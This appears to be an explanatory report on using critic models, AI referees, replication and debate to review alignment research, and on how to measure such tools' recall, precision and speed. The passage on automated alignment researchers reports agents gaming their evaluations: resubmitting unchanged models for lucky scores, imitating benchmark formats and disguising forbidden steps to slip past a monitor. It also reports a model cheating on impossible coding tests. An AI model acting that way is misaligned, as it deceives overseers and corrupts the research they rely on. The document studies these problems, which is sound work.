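# AI-assisted critique, debate and automated replication in the review of alignment research

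## What a review of alignment research must decide, and which AI tools can help

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. It includes training methods that make a language model less likely to lie, tests that reveal lying, mathematical work on what a training process can guarantee, and arguments about how far these results would hold for systems more capable than today's. As in other sciences, someone other than the author has to judge the work before people rely on it. This reviewer may be a conference referee, a colleague, a funder or a commenter on an internet forum. Reviewers can now use AI systems to list flaws, write referee reports, rerun experiments, check claims or argue both sides of a dispute.

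### Experiments, proofs and arguments

Alignment research is easier or harder to review depending mostly on what can count as evidence for it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the field along these lines in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research.

Most alignment research consists of experiments in which researchers train a model, measure what it does and compare the result with a prediction or with another model. A reviewer can look at the data, try a rival interpretation and ask for a further experiment. For theory and proofs, the reviewer checks whether each step follows from the last. Carlsmith thinks people have done decently at this even without software that verifies proofs, though a valid proof may still rest on assumptions that no real model meets.

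Conceptual research has neither kind of support. It includes descriptions of how an AI system might come to cause harm, overall strategies, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy. Reviewers have to judge such work by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith rates the human record here as weak, because disagreement in philosophy or futurism persists in a way that it rarely does in physics. Conceptual work can later become testable, however, as some early proposals for supervising advanced AI did once models improved.

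Carlsmith considers experimental alignment work about as easy to evaluate as biology or neuroscience. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts agree on what a correct answer is, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Nobody can safely deploy a dangerous system to see whether it misbehaves, so researchers measure proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and readings of a model's internal activity. What a good score on a proxy implies about a deployed system is a fuzzy question, and it arises even in ordinary-looking experimental papers. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case needs conceptual work to combine the evidence, but the two sides disagree about how much of the difficulty lies in that step.

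### Three decisions about one paper

A reviewer has to decide whether the results are real, whether they support the claims, and whether the claims matter.

Suppose a team proposes a new method of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. Before and after the training, the team gives the model 400 prompts designed to elicit deceptive answers. A second AI system, the judge, labels each answer as deceptive or not. The number of deceptive answers falls from 80 (20%) to 20 (5%), and the team releases its code.

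Chance is an unlikely explanation. If the prompts are independent of one another, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 16% to 24% before training and from about 3% to 7% after it. The paper could still be wrong in several ways:

- The trained model may refuse more often. If the judge has only two labels, every refusal counts as honesty, and a model that declines 60 prompts it used to lie about gets the same score as one that now tells the truth.
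- The judge may be faulty. Training might change the style of the lies so that the judge overlooks half of them, in which case the true rate afterwards is 10%.
- A control may be missing. Further training on ordinary questions and answers might have lowered the rate just as much, and without a comparison model nobody can credit the method.
- The code may contain an error. A script could cut long answers short before the deceptive part, or let test prompts leak into the training data.

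A coding error or a faulty judge makes the reported figures wrong. The refusals and the missing control mean that the claim fails even if the figures are accurate. A model can give fewer deceptive answers without becoming more honest, and the cause of the drop is unknown if there is no control. A reviewer could also accept every number and still doubt that the claim matters, because 400 short prompts may reveal little about a model that works unsupervised for days.

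### Why reviewing capacity has become a concern

Checks like these take expert hours, which were scarce before AI systems began doing research. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that NeurIPS received over 21,000 papers in 2025, and ICLR and ICML more than 10,000 each. Most of those papers are not about alignment, where research is also scattered across venues. According to *An alignment journal*, a plan for a new journal, traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature, conference reviewers are rushed, and work on online forums seldom gets deep expert review unless it is very popular. The journal's founders have a reason to criticize existing venues, but they also propose paying for reviews, most likely $500 to $2,000 each.

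Automated research could greatly increase the amount of work that needs review. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a single problem, how to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. The copies closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed earlier. However, the copies' best method produced no statistically significant gain when it was then tried on one of Anthropic's production models. Anthropic concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from producing ideas to evaluating them.

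A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In every round, an agent read a shared literature survey and the results so far, chose a training method and described it in a "mini-paper" without results. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent the model to a separate evaluator.

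The evaluator scored each model on three to five benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with a scoring rule. For each benchmark it computed the share of the remaining gap that the method had closed:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore closes half its gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if the score on any one benchmark does not improve.

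For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method did better on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and no feedback, while the automated result is the highest of roughly 150 scores, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the result.

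The agents produced 1,601 methods, which Chen and colleagues say is too many for a person to inspect by rerunning them. Just reading each mini-paper and its code, at an hour apiece, would take one person forty working weeks.

So AI systems did much of the checking. One monitor, again Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and blocked any method that used benchmark data or borrowed training data from a stronger model. Another compared each mini-paper with its code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper omitted a detail needed to reproduce the run. After the runs, a third monitor searched the agents' records for cheating and confirmed 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden step to get it past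 the monitor. The count excludes any cheating the monitor missed, and the same model did the research and confirmed the cheating.

People checked the benchmarks at an earlier stage. For each candidate benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to see whether the labels were right and whether the responses showed the behaviour in question or only a misunderstanding of the test. The researchers also told the agents that refusing or hedging could not raise a score, which guards against the first flaw in the imagined paper.

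People also had to decide what the scores meant, and the published descriptions differ. The first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, said in its main results that the reported methods preserve general capability. The revision says "largely preserves" and drops "Reliably" from the title. Anthropic's summary for a wider public, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, describes fixes "without degrading capabilities". An appendix to the revised paper is more cautious. It reports that scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed because the test has so few items that the check reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The data were sound, but a reviewer had to notice that the test was too coarse to establish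 that no capability was lost.

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-made research to be harder to find than errors in human work. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. The volume of work can hide connections between results, systems that share training data may share errors, and people may eventually be unable to follow some arguments. This is mostly a forecast, since the evidence that Bowkis and colleagues cite concerns errors that people did catch, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. The point about shared errors has some early support. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that independent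 reruns of automated alignment research converged on the same strategies and the same failure modes. If AI systems do share errors, agreement from a second system adds less assurance than agreement from a second person would.

### The tools

Scalable oversight methods help people judge AI outputs they could not judge reliably unaided. Several tools apply this idea, or something close to it, to research papers.

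A critic model is an AI model trained or prompted to point out specific flaws in a piece of work. One example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to review code. In an early experiment described in OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found the intended flaw in deliberately misleading summaries 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them.

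An AI referee reads a whole paper and writes a review. It might object that the imagined paper lacks a comparison model with ordinary training, but it could not find a bug in the script without the code.

Reproduction means rerunning the original code on the original data to check the reported results, while replication means testing the finding again with a new implementation or new data. If the imagined team's judge mistakes refusals for honesty, rerunning the team's code would still return 5%, but a replication with a better judge could expose the mistake.

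In claim-by-claim checking, an AI system splits a paper into claims and looks for evidence for or against each one. The monitor in the August study did a narrow version of this when it compared mini-papers with code.

In a debate, two AI advocates argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI advocate argues for one answer, to find out whether having an opposing advocate helps the judge.

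Few studies have tested any of these tools on alignment papers. Such a test needs papers whose flaws are already known, to measure recall (the share of real flaws that a review finds) and precision (the share of reported flaws that are real). OpenAI's experiment used summaries of short stories, Wikipedia articles and similar texts. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests AI agents on findings from the social and behavioural sciences, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* covers AI conferences in general. *ReviewerToo* (2025), a study of AI referees, includes a paper arguing that safety training changes little more than the first few words of a model's answers, but an error rate cannot be estimated from one example. Chen and colleagues ran AI monitors over 1,601 alignment methods, but they did so to police their experiment, and the number of rejections does not show how many were correct.

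Most of the evidence must therefore come from other fields, and how well it transfers depends on the kind of flaw. The imagined paper's evaluation script is ordinary code, so a tool that finds bugs in other code has a fair chance of finding them there. Finding bugs is much weaker evidence that the tool can judge whether 400 prompts are a good proxy for deception.

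## How to tell a more accurate review from a faster one

A reviewer who uses an AI tool can see that the work took less time, but will find it much harder to judge whether the review is more accurate, because they don't know which flaws it missed. Measuring accuracy requires an answer key, a list of the paper's real flaws drawn up independently of the review.

### Four measurements

Two fractions describe what a review found:

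recall = real flaws reported / all real flaws in the paper

precision = real flaws reported / all flaws reported

Missed flaws lower a review's recall, and false accusations (called hallucinated flaws when an AI makes them) lower its precision. A reviewer can easily raise recall while lowering precision by objecting to every sentence, or do the reverse by reporting only one obvious error.

Unaided experts often have low recall. In a study described in *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, a journal added nine major errors to reports of published medical trials and sent them to 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the errors on average, a recall of 0.29. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes several such experiments and reports that reviewers usually find between a quarter and a third of the errors, and that training helps little. A tool that raised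 recall to 0.5 would therefore be a real advance, though it would still miss half the flaws.

Recall also depends on what counts as finding a flaw. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Together, three AI reviewers made only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers made, though they commented on the same part of the paper for 83%. The human criticisms were not a definitive list of flaws, but the gap shows how much a lenient matching rule could inflate recall.

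The third measurement concerns the decision at the end of the review, such as whether to accept a paper or whether its main claim stands:

verdict accuracy = correct verdicts / all verdicts

The reviewer's verdict on a paper needs its own score, because a reviewer may find most of the paper's flaws and still approve it after mistaking the decisive flaw for a minor one.

The last is time:

time per review = total reviewer minutes / number of reviews

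Review time should run from when the reviewer receives the paper until the review is finished, including the time spent writing prompts, waiting for the tool and checking its output.

### A paper with ten flaws

Suppose a paper has ten real flaws, and the same reviewer could assess it without a tool, with Tool A or with Tool B. The figures below describe the final review the reviewer submits in each case.

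| | Real flaws reported | False accusations | Flaws missed | Minutes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | 1 | 5 | 90 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| With Tool A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| With Tool B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Tool A saves an hour and changes nothing else. Tool B saves the same hour and finds three more flaws, but it also leads the reviewer to make two more false accusations. Which tool is better depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. If a missed flaw costs *m* and a false accusation costs *f*, the total cost of the mistakes is:

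Tool A: 5*m* + *f*

Tool B: 2*m* + 3*f*

Tool B is better when 3*m* is greater than 2*f*, that is, when a false accusation is less than one and a half times as bad as a missed flaw.

Suppose a missed flaw wastes ten hours of a later team's work, and a false accusation takes the authors two hours to rebut. Tool A's mistakes then take up 52 hours and Tool B's take up 26. If a false accusation instead takes up 20 hours, perhaps because it delays a sound safety test, the totals are 70 hours for Tool A and 80 for Tool B. Real flaws also differ in importance, so a careful study would weight each one. In a paper about a training method for honesty, for example, a missing control matters more than a mislabelled chart.

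Some tools save time but lose accuracy. For these, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates a break-even point by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task that get through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks breaks even at 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes per error. It is worth using only if each of those errors takes less than ten hours to deal with later.

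A reviewer can also save time by checking less. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked drafted business briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment involved one AI model and no people, but a person who trusts a tool too much could become faster in the same way.

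### Comments, length, ratings and agreement

Evaluations of review tools often report quantities that are easier to collect than recall and precision, such as the number of comments. This count adds real and false flaws together, so the eleven comments made with Tool B could just as well have been five real flaws and six false ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught about as many with 512 comments as with 704. Systems that commented more did tend to catch more errors, but nobody checked how many of their other comments were correct.

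Length is also a poor guide to a review's accuracy. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten reviews from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS by repeating summaries, abstracts and the wording of the review form. This raised the average length from 268 to 755 words without adding any new criticism. They randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers either an original or a padded version. The padded reviews scored 4.29 out of 7 and the originals 3.73.

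*On the peer review reports* (2023) found that papers with longer referee reports later received more citations, which is some evidence that longer reviews are better. A long report may well contain more useful criticism, but the finding is only a correlation, and citations measure attention rather than correctness. Length is an even weaker sign of effort when an AI system can produce another page in seconds.

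Authors' opinions of reviews depend heavily on the recommendation. Goldberg and colleagues compared 418 pairs of ratings. In each pair, one author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were similar in length, and other people had rated them about equally good. Authors still rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on a seven-point scale. A tool that becomes more lenient could therefore seem more helpful to authors.

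Surveys of a wider group still collect opinions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and chairs at the AI conference AAAI-26, where every paper under full review received an AI review. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. To measure whether the system caught errors, the researchers had to test it separately on papers they had altered.

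Conference decisions are unreliable, so a review's agreement with them is a less objective measure of accuracy than it looks. In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, one committee accepted 43 and the other 44, but only 22 were on both lists (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

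*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version of the experiment at NeurIPS 2021. Two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. If they had decided at random with the same acceptance rate, they would have disagreed on 35.1%. On average, each committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, nearly the same share as in 2014.

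Agreement with a committee's decisions is a poor target for an AI referee. The 2021 committees agreed with each other on 77% of the papers. Since each accepted only about 23%, a program that rejected every paper without reading it would also have matched a committee's decision about 77% of the time.

When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the senior reviewers about papers on which the committees had split, 48% of the responses described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or a faulty method that the other had missed. A tool scored on its agreement with the committee that missed the error would get credit for missing it too. Even perfect agreement between committees would not show that their decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would be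 consistent and wrong.

### Comparing people, AI and the two together

To find out what a tool adds, researchers need at least three randomly assigned groups, or arms: experts reviewing papers alone (independent review), the AI reviewing alone, and experts reviewing with the AI's output (assisted review). If reviewers chose whether to use the tool, those who chose it might be busier or more enthusiastic than the rest, and the results would partly reflect that difference.

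Without the AI-only arm, a gain from using the tool can be misleading. Suppose experts find 50% of flaws alone and 70% with the tool, so the tool appears to help. If the AI alone finds 80%, the experts have discarded some of its correct findings, and we can only tell whether they removed enough false ones to justify that by comparing precision.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people who could talk to a model answered multiple-choice questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. On specialized exam questions, people alone averaged 57%, the best version of the model scored 66%, and people with the model averaged 75%. On questions about a long story, which people had only five minutes to answer, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

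The experiment was a proof of concept, and its design limits what it implies for peer review. Every participant did the assisted questions before the unassisted ones and saw the correct answer after each question. Bowman and colleagues also deliberately chose participants who weren't experts. From each group of five, they excluded one person who had done much better than the others without help. One scored 84% on the exam questions and the other 89% on the stories, both higher than the model. An experienced alignment researcher reviewing a paper in their own specialty may be more like those two than the eight who remained, so a study of review tools has to recruit experts.

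Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, came closer to this design. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published social science. Some teams worked without AI, some had AI assistance, and some gave an AI only minimal guidance. In the published version, *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), AI assistance brought no measurable advantage over working without AI and was associated with reduced detection of major errors, which a survey of people who expected the tool to help would not have revealed.

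Researchers also have to time the work as it happens. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) reports that AI reduced the effort of reproducing computing experiments by a factor of four to six. The team based this comparison on its memory of how long similar work had taken, and acknowledges that the remembered times may be too high and that the result is not a measured speedup.

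One study can measure both accuracy and review time. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) compared people's checks of court cases with and without an AI assistant. With the assistant, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 24% to 34%. But the cases contained so few defects that some apparent changes in recall depended on one or two cases. Overall accuracy can rise just because reviewers correctly pass more sound items, so a study of review tools needs enough flawed papers to measure recall separately.

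An assisted reviewer may also improve just by looking at the paper again. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that controls for this. Fifty students will each complete a first review that they cannot later change. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. The students are not experts, but the same procedure would work with people who are.

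Finally, whoever scores the reviews should not know which arm of the study they came from. Lijo recommends the same blind audit of assisted and unassisted work for any claim that AI saves time.

### Where the answer key comes from

Most trials of peer review have used papers whose flaws nobody had listed beforehand. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* covers 22 randomized trials, of which 20 used ordinary submissions and two used manuscripts with errors added. Each of the three main ways to build a list of a paper's flaws introduces its own bias.

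Researchers can plant known errors in a paper, as OpenAI did with code for CriticGPT. Because they know exactly what they changed, they can calculate recall for those errors and give people and AI systems the same test.

The result depends on which errors the testers plant. The first errors Litvak planted were so basic that AI models caught nearly all of them. He made the test harder by deleting information, such as a sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated. He also spread the errors evenly over the categories of a 62-part list, although nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. If the tools are worst at the most common kind, their recall will be higher on the test than on real papers.

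A test with planted errors does not measure precision, because the original papers had their own flaws, which Litvak did not assess. A comment that matches no planted error could be false or could identify a real flaw. The answer key was also not fully independent of the models tested, since Litvak built the test with Claude and then used it on Claude models, among others. An AI judge decided which comments matched which errors. Litvak spot-checked the results but did not verify all 100 errors by hand.

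*Tampered ML* (2026) avoids part of this problem with a narrower task, in which an AI system has to pick the sounder of two short, closely matched designs for a machine-learning experiment. Other weaknesses matter less when both designs share them. But the score is a form of verdict accuracy, and it does not show whether the system would have noticed the flaw in a full paper without a second version for comparison.

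Researchers can also test a review tool on papers that were later corrected or retracted, as the SPOT benchmark does. The errors in these papers are real, and at least one of them got past the original reviewers. But the answer key contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported. If the tool finds another genuine error, that error is scored as a false positive, which makes the tool's precision look worse than it is. Recall may look better than it is if the retraction notice was in the model's training data or the model can find it online. Kim and colleagues guarded against a similar leak by blocking their AI reviewers from the publishers' websites, where the human reviews were available. Alignment research posted on a forum may have no journal to issue a correction.

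Experts can instead judge each reported flaw after the reviews are in. In a study by Kim and colleagues, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. This method measures precision directly, and experts can recognize a real flaw that no one had listed beforehand. It cannot measure full recall, because the experts never see a flaw that every reviewer missed.

The experts also disagree with each other. When a second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms, the two scientists agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct. But most criticisms were correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, which is less sensitive to lopsided ratings and was 0.82. The scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time on how much a correct criticism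 mattered. Style may influence such ratings too, given how well the padded NeurIPS reviews did.

A study can estimate recall by planting errors in a paper, and precision by asking experts to judge the remaining comments. With an alignment paper, researchers could remove a control group, introduce a bug into the evaluation code or swap the labels on some test answers, and experts would agree that each change was an error. They might not agree on whether 400 short prompts are enough to test for deception, so that question cannot go into the answer key.

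## Asking a critic model to find flaws

The case for using a critic model rests on the assumption that people can check an objection more easily than they can find it themselves. A reviewer with a critic should then find more real flaws for the same effort, unless checking false objections takes up the time saved.

### Early experiments with summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the full account of OpenAI's early experiment with misleading summaries. They trained a language model to critique short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text, by imitating critiques from paid labellers. One flawed summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom without saying that the kingdom was in a video game.

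Labellers wrote as many critiques of each summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but they found more major and critical ones too.

The labellers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they accepted, so they might have been approving false ones. To check, Saunders and colleagues asked the people who had written the misleading summaries to judge the critiques. Assistance raised the number of critiques these writers considered valid from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, with little loss of precision (71% of critiques were valid with assistance and 73% without it). Assisted labellers took slightly longer because they had more critiques to write.

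The task was easy, taking a person ten minutes at most, and had no objective answer key. The model's critiques were also less helpful than the ones people wrote. The experiment showed that a mediocre critic can help a reviewer who would otherwise overlook flaws, but a research paper is much harder to judge than a summary.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not report

A critic can miss a flaw because the model fails to detect it, or because the model detects it and leaves it out of the critique. Saunders and colleagues tried to measure how often the second happens by using the same model in two ways:

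1. The model writes two answers to a question. Acting as a classifier, it estimates how likely each answer is to contain a flaw, and the researchers keep the answer with the lower estimate.
2. The model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges how serious the flaw in each critique is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one.

The researchers then compare the quality of the answers each method kept. A randomly chosen answer should beat another answer from the same model half the time, and with two answers to choose from, even a perfect method could win only 75% of the time. If the classifier's choices won 60% of comparisons and the critiques' choices won 55%, the five-point gap would mean that the model had some information about quality that it did not put into its critiques.

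The gap depended on the task. It was positive for summaries, where it was about the same for small and large models, and for a logic puzzle, but negative for addition and reading-comprehension questions. A positive gap does not always mean that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that a classifier might give a summary a low rating because its style resembles a careless writer's, without identifying anything wrong in it.

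McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) looked for the same gap in code. Their paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, introduced CriticGPT. They trained classifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's score is therefore a poor guide to what a model can detect, and McAleese and colleagues left the size of the gap an open question.

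*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When researchers put an error into that reasoning, a model could often recover and answer correctly, and its internal activity differed measurably from runs without the error. But it recovered from its own mistakes in no more than 1.9% of cases. This was self-correction rather than review, but it is a reason to be careful with tests that use planted errors, since models may handle them differently from natural ones.

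*Critique-RL* (2025) describes training a model in two stages, first to tell good answers from bad and then to write critiques that help correct the bad ones. These two abilities also need separate tests. According to *RealCritic* (2025), an earlier benchmark counted a critique as good whenever its final verdict was correct, and so gave full marks to some poor critiques.

A reviewer can ask a critic model how likely a claim is to be wrong, as well as what is wrong with it. If the critic gives a high probability but identifies no flaw, that is a reason to recheck that part of the paper, but it doesn't give the authors an objection they could answer.

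### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

CriticGPT is a model from the GPT-4 family that reviews answers written by ChatGPT, mostly short Python programs. It quotes a passage from the answer and attaches a comment that explains the problem, and it may do this several times in one critique. McAleese and colleagues trained it in four steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs difficult, the researchers asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.
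2. The contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how good it was overall.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings.
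4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the critic so that it wrote critiques to which the reward model gave high scores.

Contractors could check critiques against the inserted bugs. They agreed much more often about whether a critique had caught one of these bugs than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, probably because the ratings they learned from were less consistent.

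When CriticGPT is in use, a search procedure chooses the final critique. The program makes the critic begin a quotation, samples four ways of continuing, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another quotation to each of these. The first round produces four critiques and the next three produce eight each, which gives 28 candidates. The program picks the one with the highest total:

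total = reward score + *b* × number of quoted passages

The bonus *b* controls how long the critique will be. Suppose critique A makes two comments and has a reward score of 1.0. Critique B makes the same two comments and adds two more, one about a real bug and one about a bug that does not exist. The reward model gives B a score of 0.7.

| | Reward score | Total if *b* = 0.1 | Total if *b* = 0.2 |
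|---|---|---|---|
| A (two comments) | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| B (four comments) | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The program returns A with the smaller bonus, missing a real bug, and B with the larger one, which includes both the real bug and the hallucinated one. Raising *b* lets in comments that the reward model rates as doubtful, some of which are correct. McAleese and colleagues used four values of *b*, which gave averages of two, three, four and five comments, and report most of their results for the value that averaged four comments. They do not know which value would help human reviewers most.

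### What CriticGPT added to human review

The study compared people alone, the critic alone and people with the critic. On code with inserted bugs, CriticGPT caught many more bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. On natural errors, which ChatGPT had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of comparisons. The natural errors better represent ordinary work, although a person had already noticed all of them.

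Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks because the contractors often deleted comments they disagreed with. Critiques by contractors working alone contained the fewest. This suggests that most of the comprehensiveness came from CriticGPT, and that the contractors helped mainly by removing some of its false or trivial comments.

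McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, they showed the critique to another contractor, who marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate exercise without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers.

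The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in half of the answers, the downgrades would amount to 12% of all answers. The contractors had also just read an argument against the answer, and some may have accepted a bad one. But the critic evidently helped people find problems that an ordinary second reading often missed.

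Contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to write a critique, but the paper and its appendices don't give a separate figure for those who had CriticGPT's help, so whether that help saved time is unknown.

An experiment in an appendix tested whether critiques helped contractors reach the right verdict. The contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one correct and one incorrect, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution and could not run the code. The critiques came from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, and did not significantly improve accuracy. The researchers had needed many attempts to generate solutions this hard to judge, and a single critique rarely identified the bug. Difficult research papers may present the same problem, because their arguments may have taken months to develop and a critic reads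 them once.

The main results also come from short, single-file programs with bugs that a reviewer can locate in a specific passage. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python but often lacked knowledge of the specific library or subject, so a specialist would probably gain less from a critic. Before the search was added, CriticGPT had learned in training to omit many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Flaws peculiar to alignment research, such as a model recognizing a test, would be rarer still in a collection of ordinary Python bugs.

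### Why critics report flaws that do not exist

In one sample that McAleese and colleagues published, CriticGPT reviewed a short encryption program. It flagged the choice of library name and an unused security check as problems to fix. The researchers note that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but a reader who doesn't know the library would struggle to tell which.

Several things encourage such errors. A critic that makes more claims is more likely to hit a real flaw, and McAleese and colleagues found that the models that hallucinated most also tended to catch the most bugs. Training can reinforce these errors, because raters who cannot check an obscure claim may rate it well if it sounds right, and the reward model then learns to favour similar claims.

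The wording of the request also affects the critique. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts can make them even more critical and lead them to produce persuasive explanations for wrong judgements. A reviewer who replaces a simple question with a page of instructions may therefore get more objections, with a smaller share of them valid.

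Many other false objections come from missing information. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for code review, attributes most false alarms to a poor understanding of the surrounding code and the project's conventions. A critic that sees only the methods section of a paper could similarly object that a control is missing when the authors describe it in an appendix.

Keeping only the objections that several models agree on can fail to filter out false ones. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them instructed to refute the claim, unanimously agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a security hole. A single practical test showed that the hole did not exist. *SWR-Bench* reports that different runs of a critic miss different defects and that merging their results improves detection. Repeated runs can therefore still be useful for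 finding candidate flaws, but the merged list needs checking.

False objections also create work for other people. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, used to pay outsiders for reports of security bugs. They ended the scheme after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote*.

### Critics in everyday code review

Companies now run critics on most of their code, and users soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical deployment. Their paper, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describes the reviewer OpenAI built after it, which can read the whole codebase and run programs. With these abilities, GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

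Trębacz and colleagues put precision before recall. In their view, the system should make a comment only if its expected value is positive:

value = *p* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

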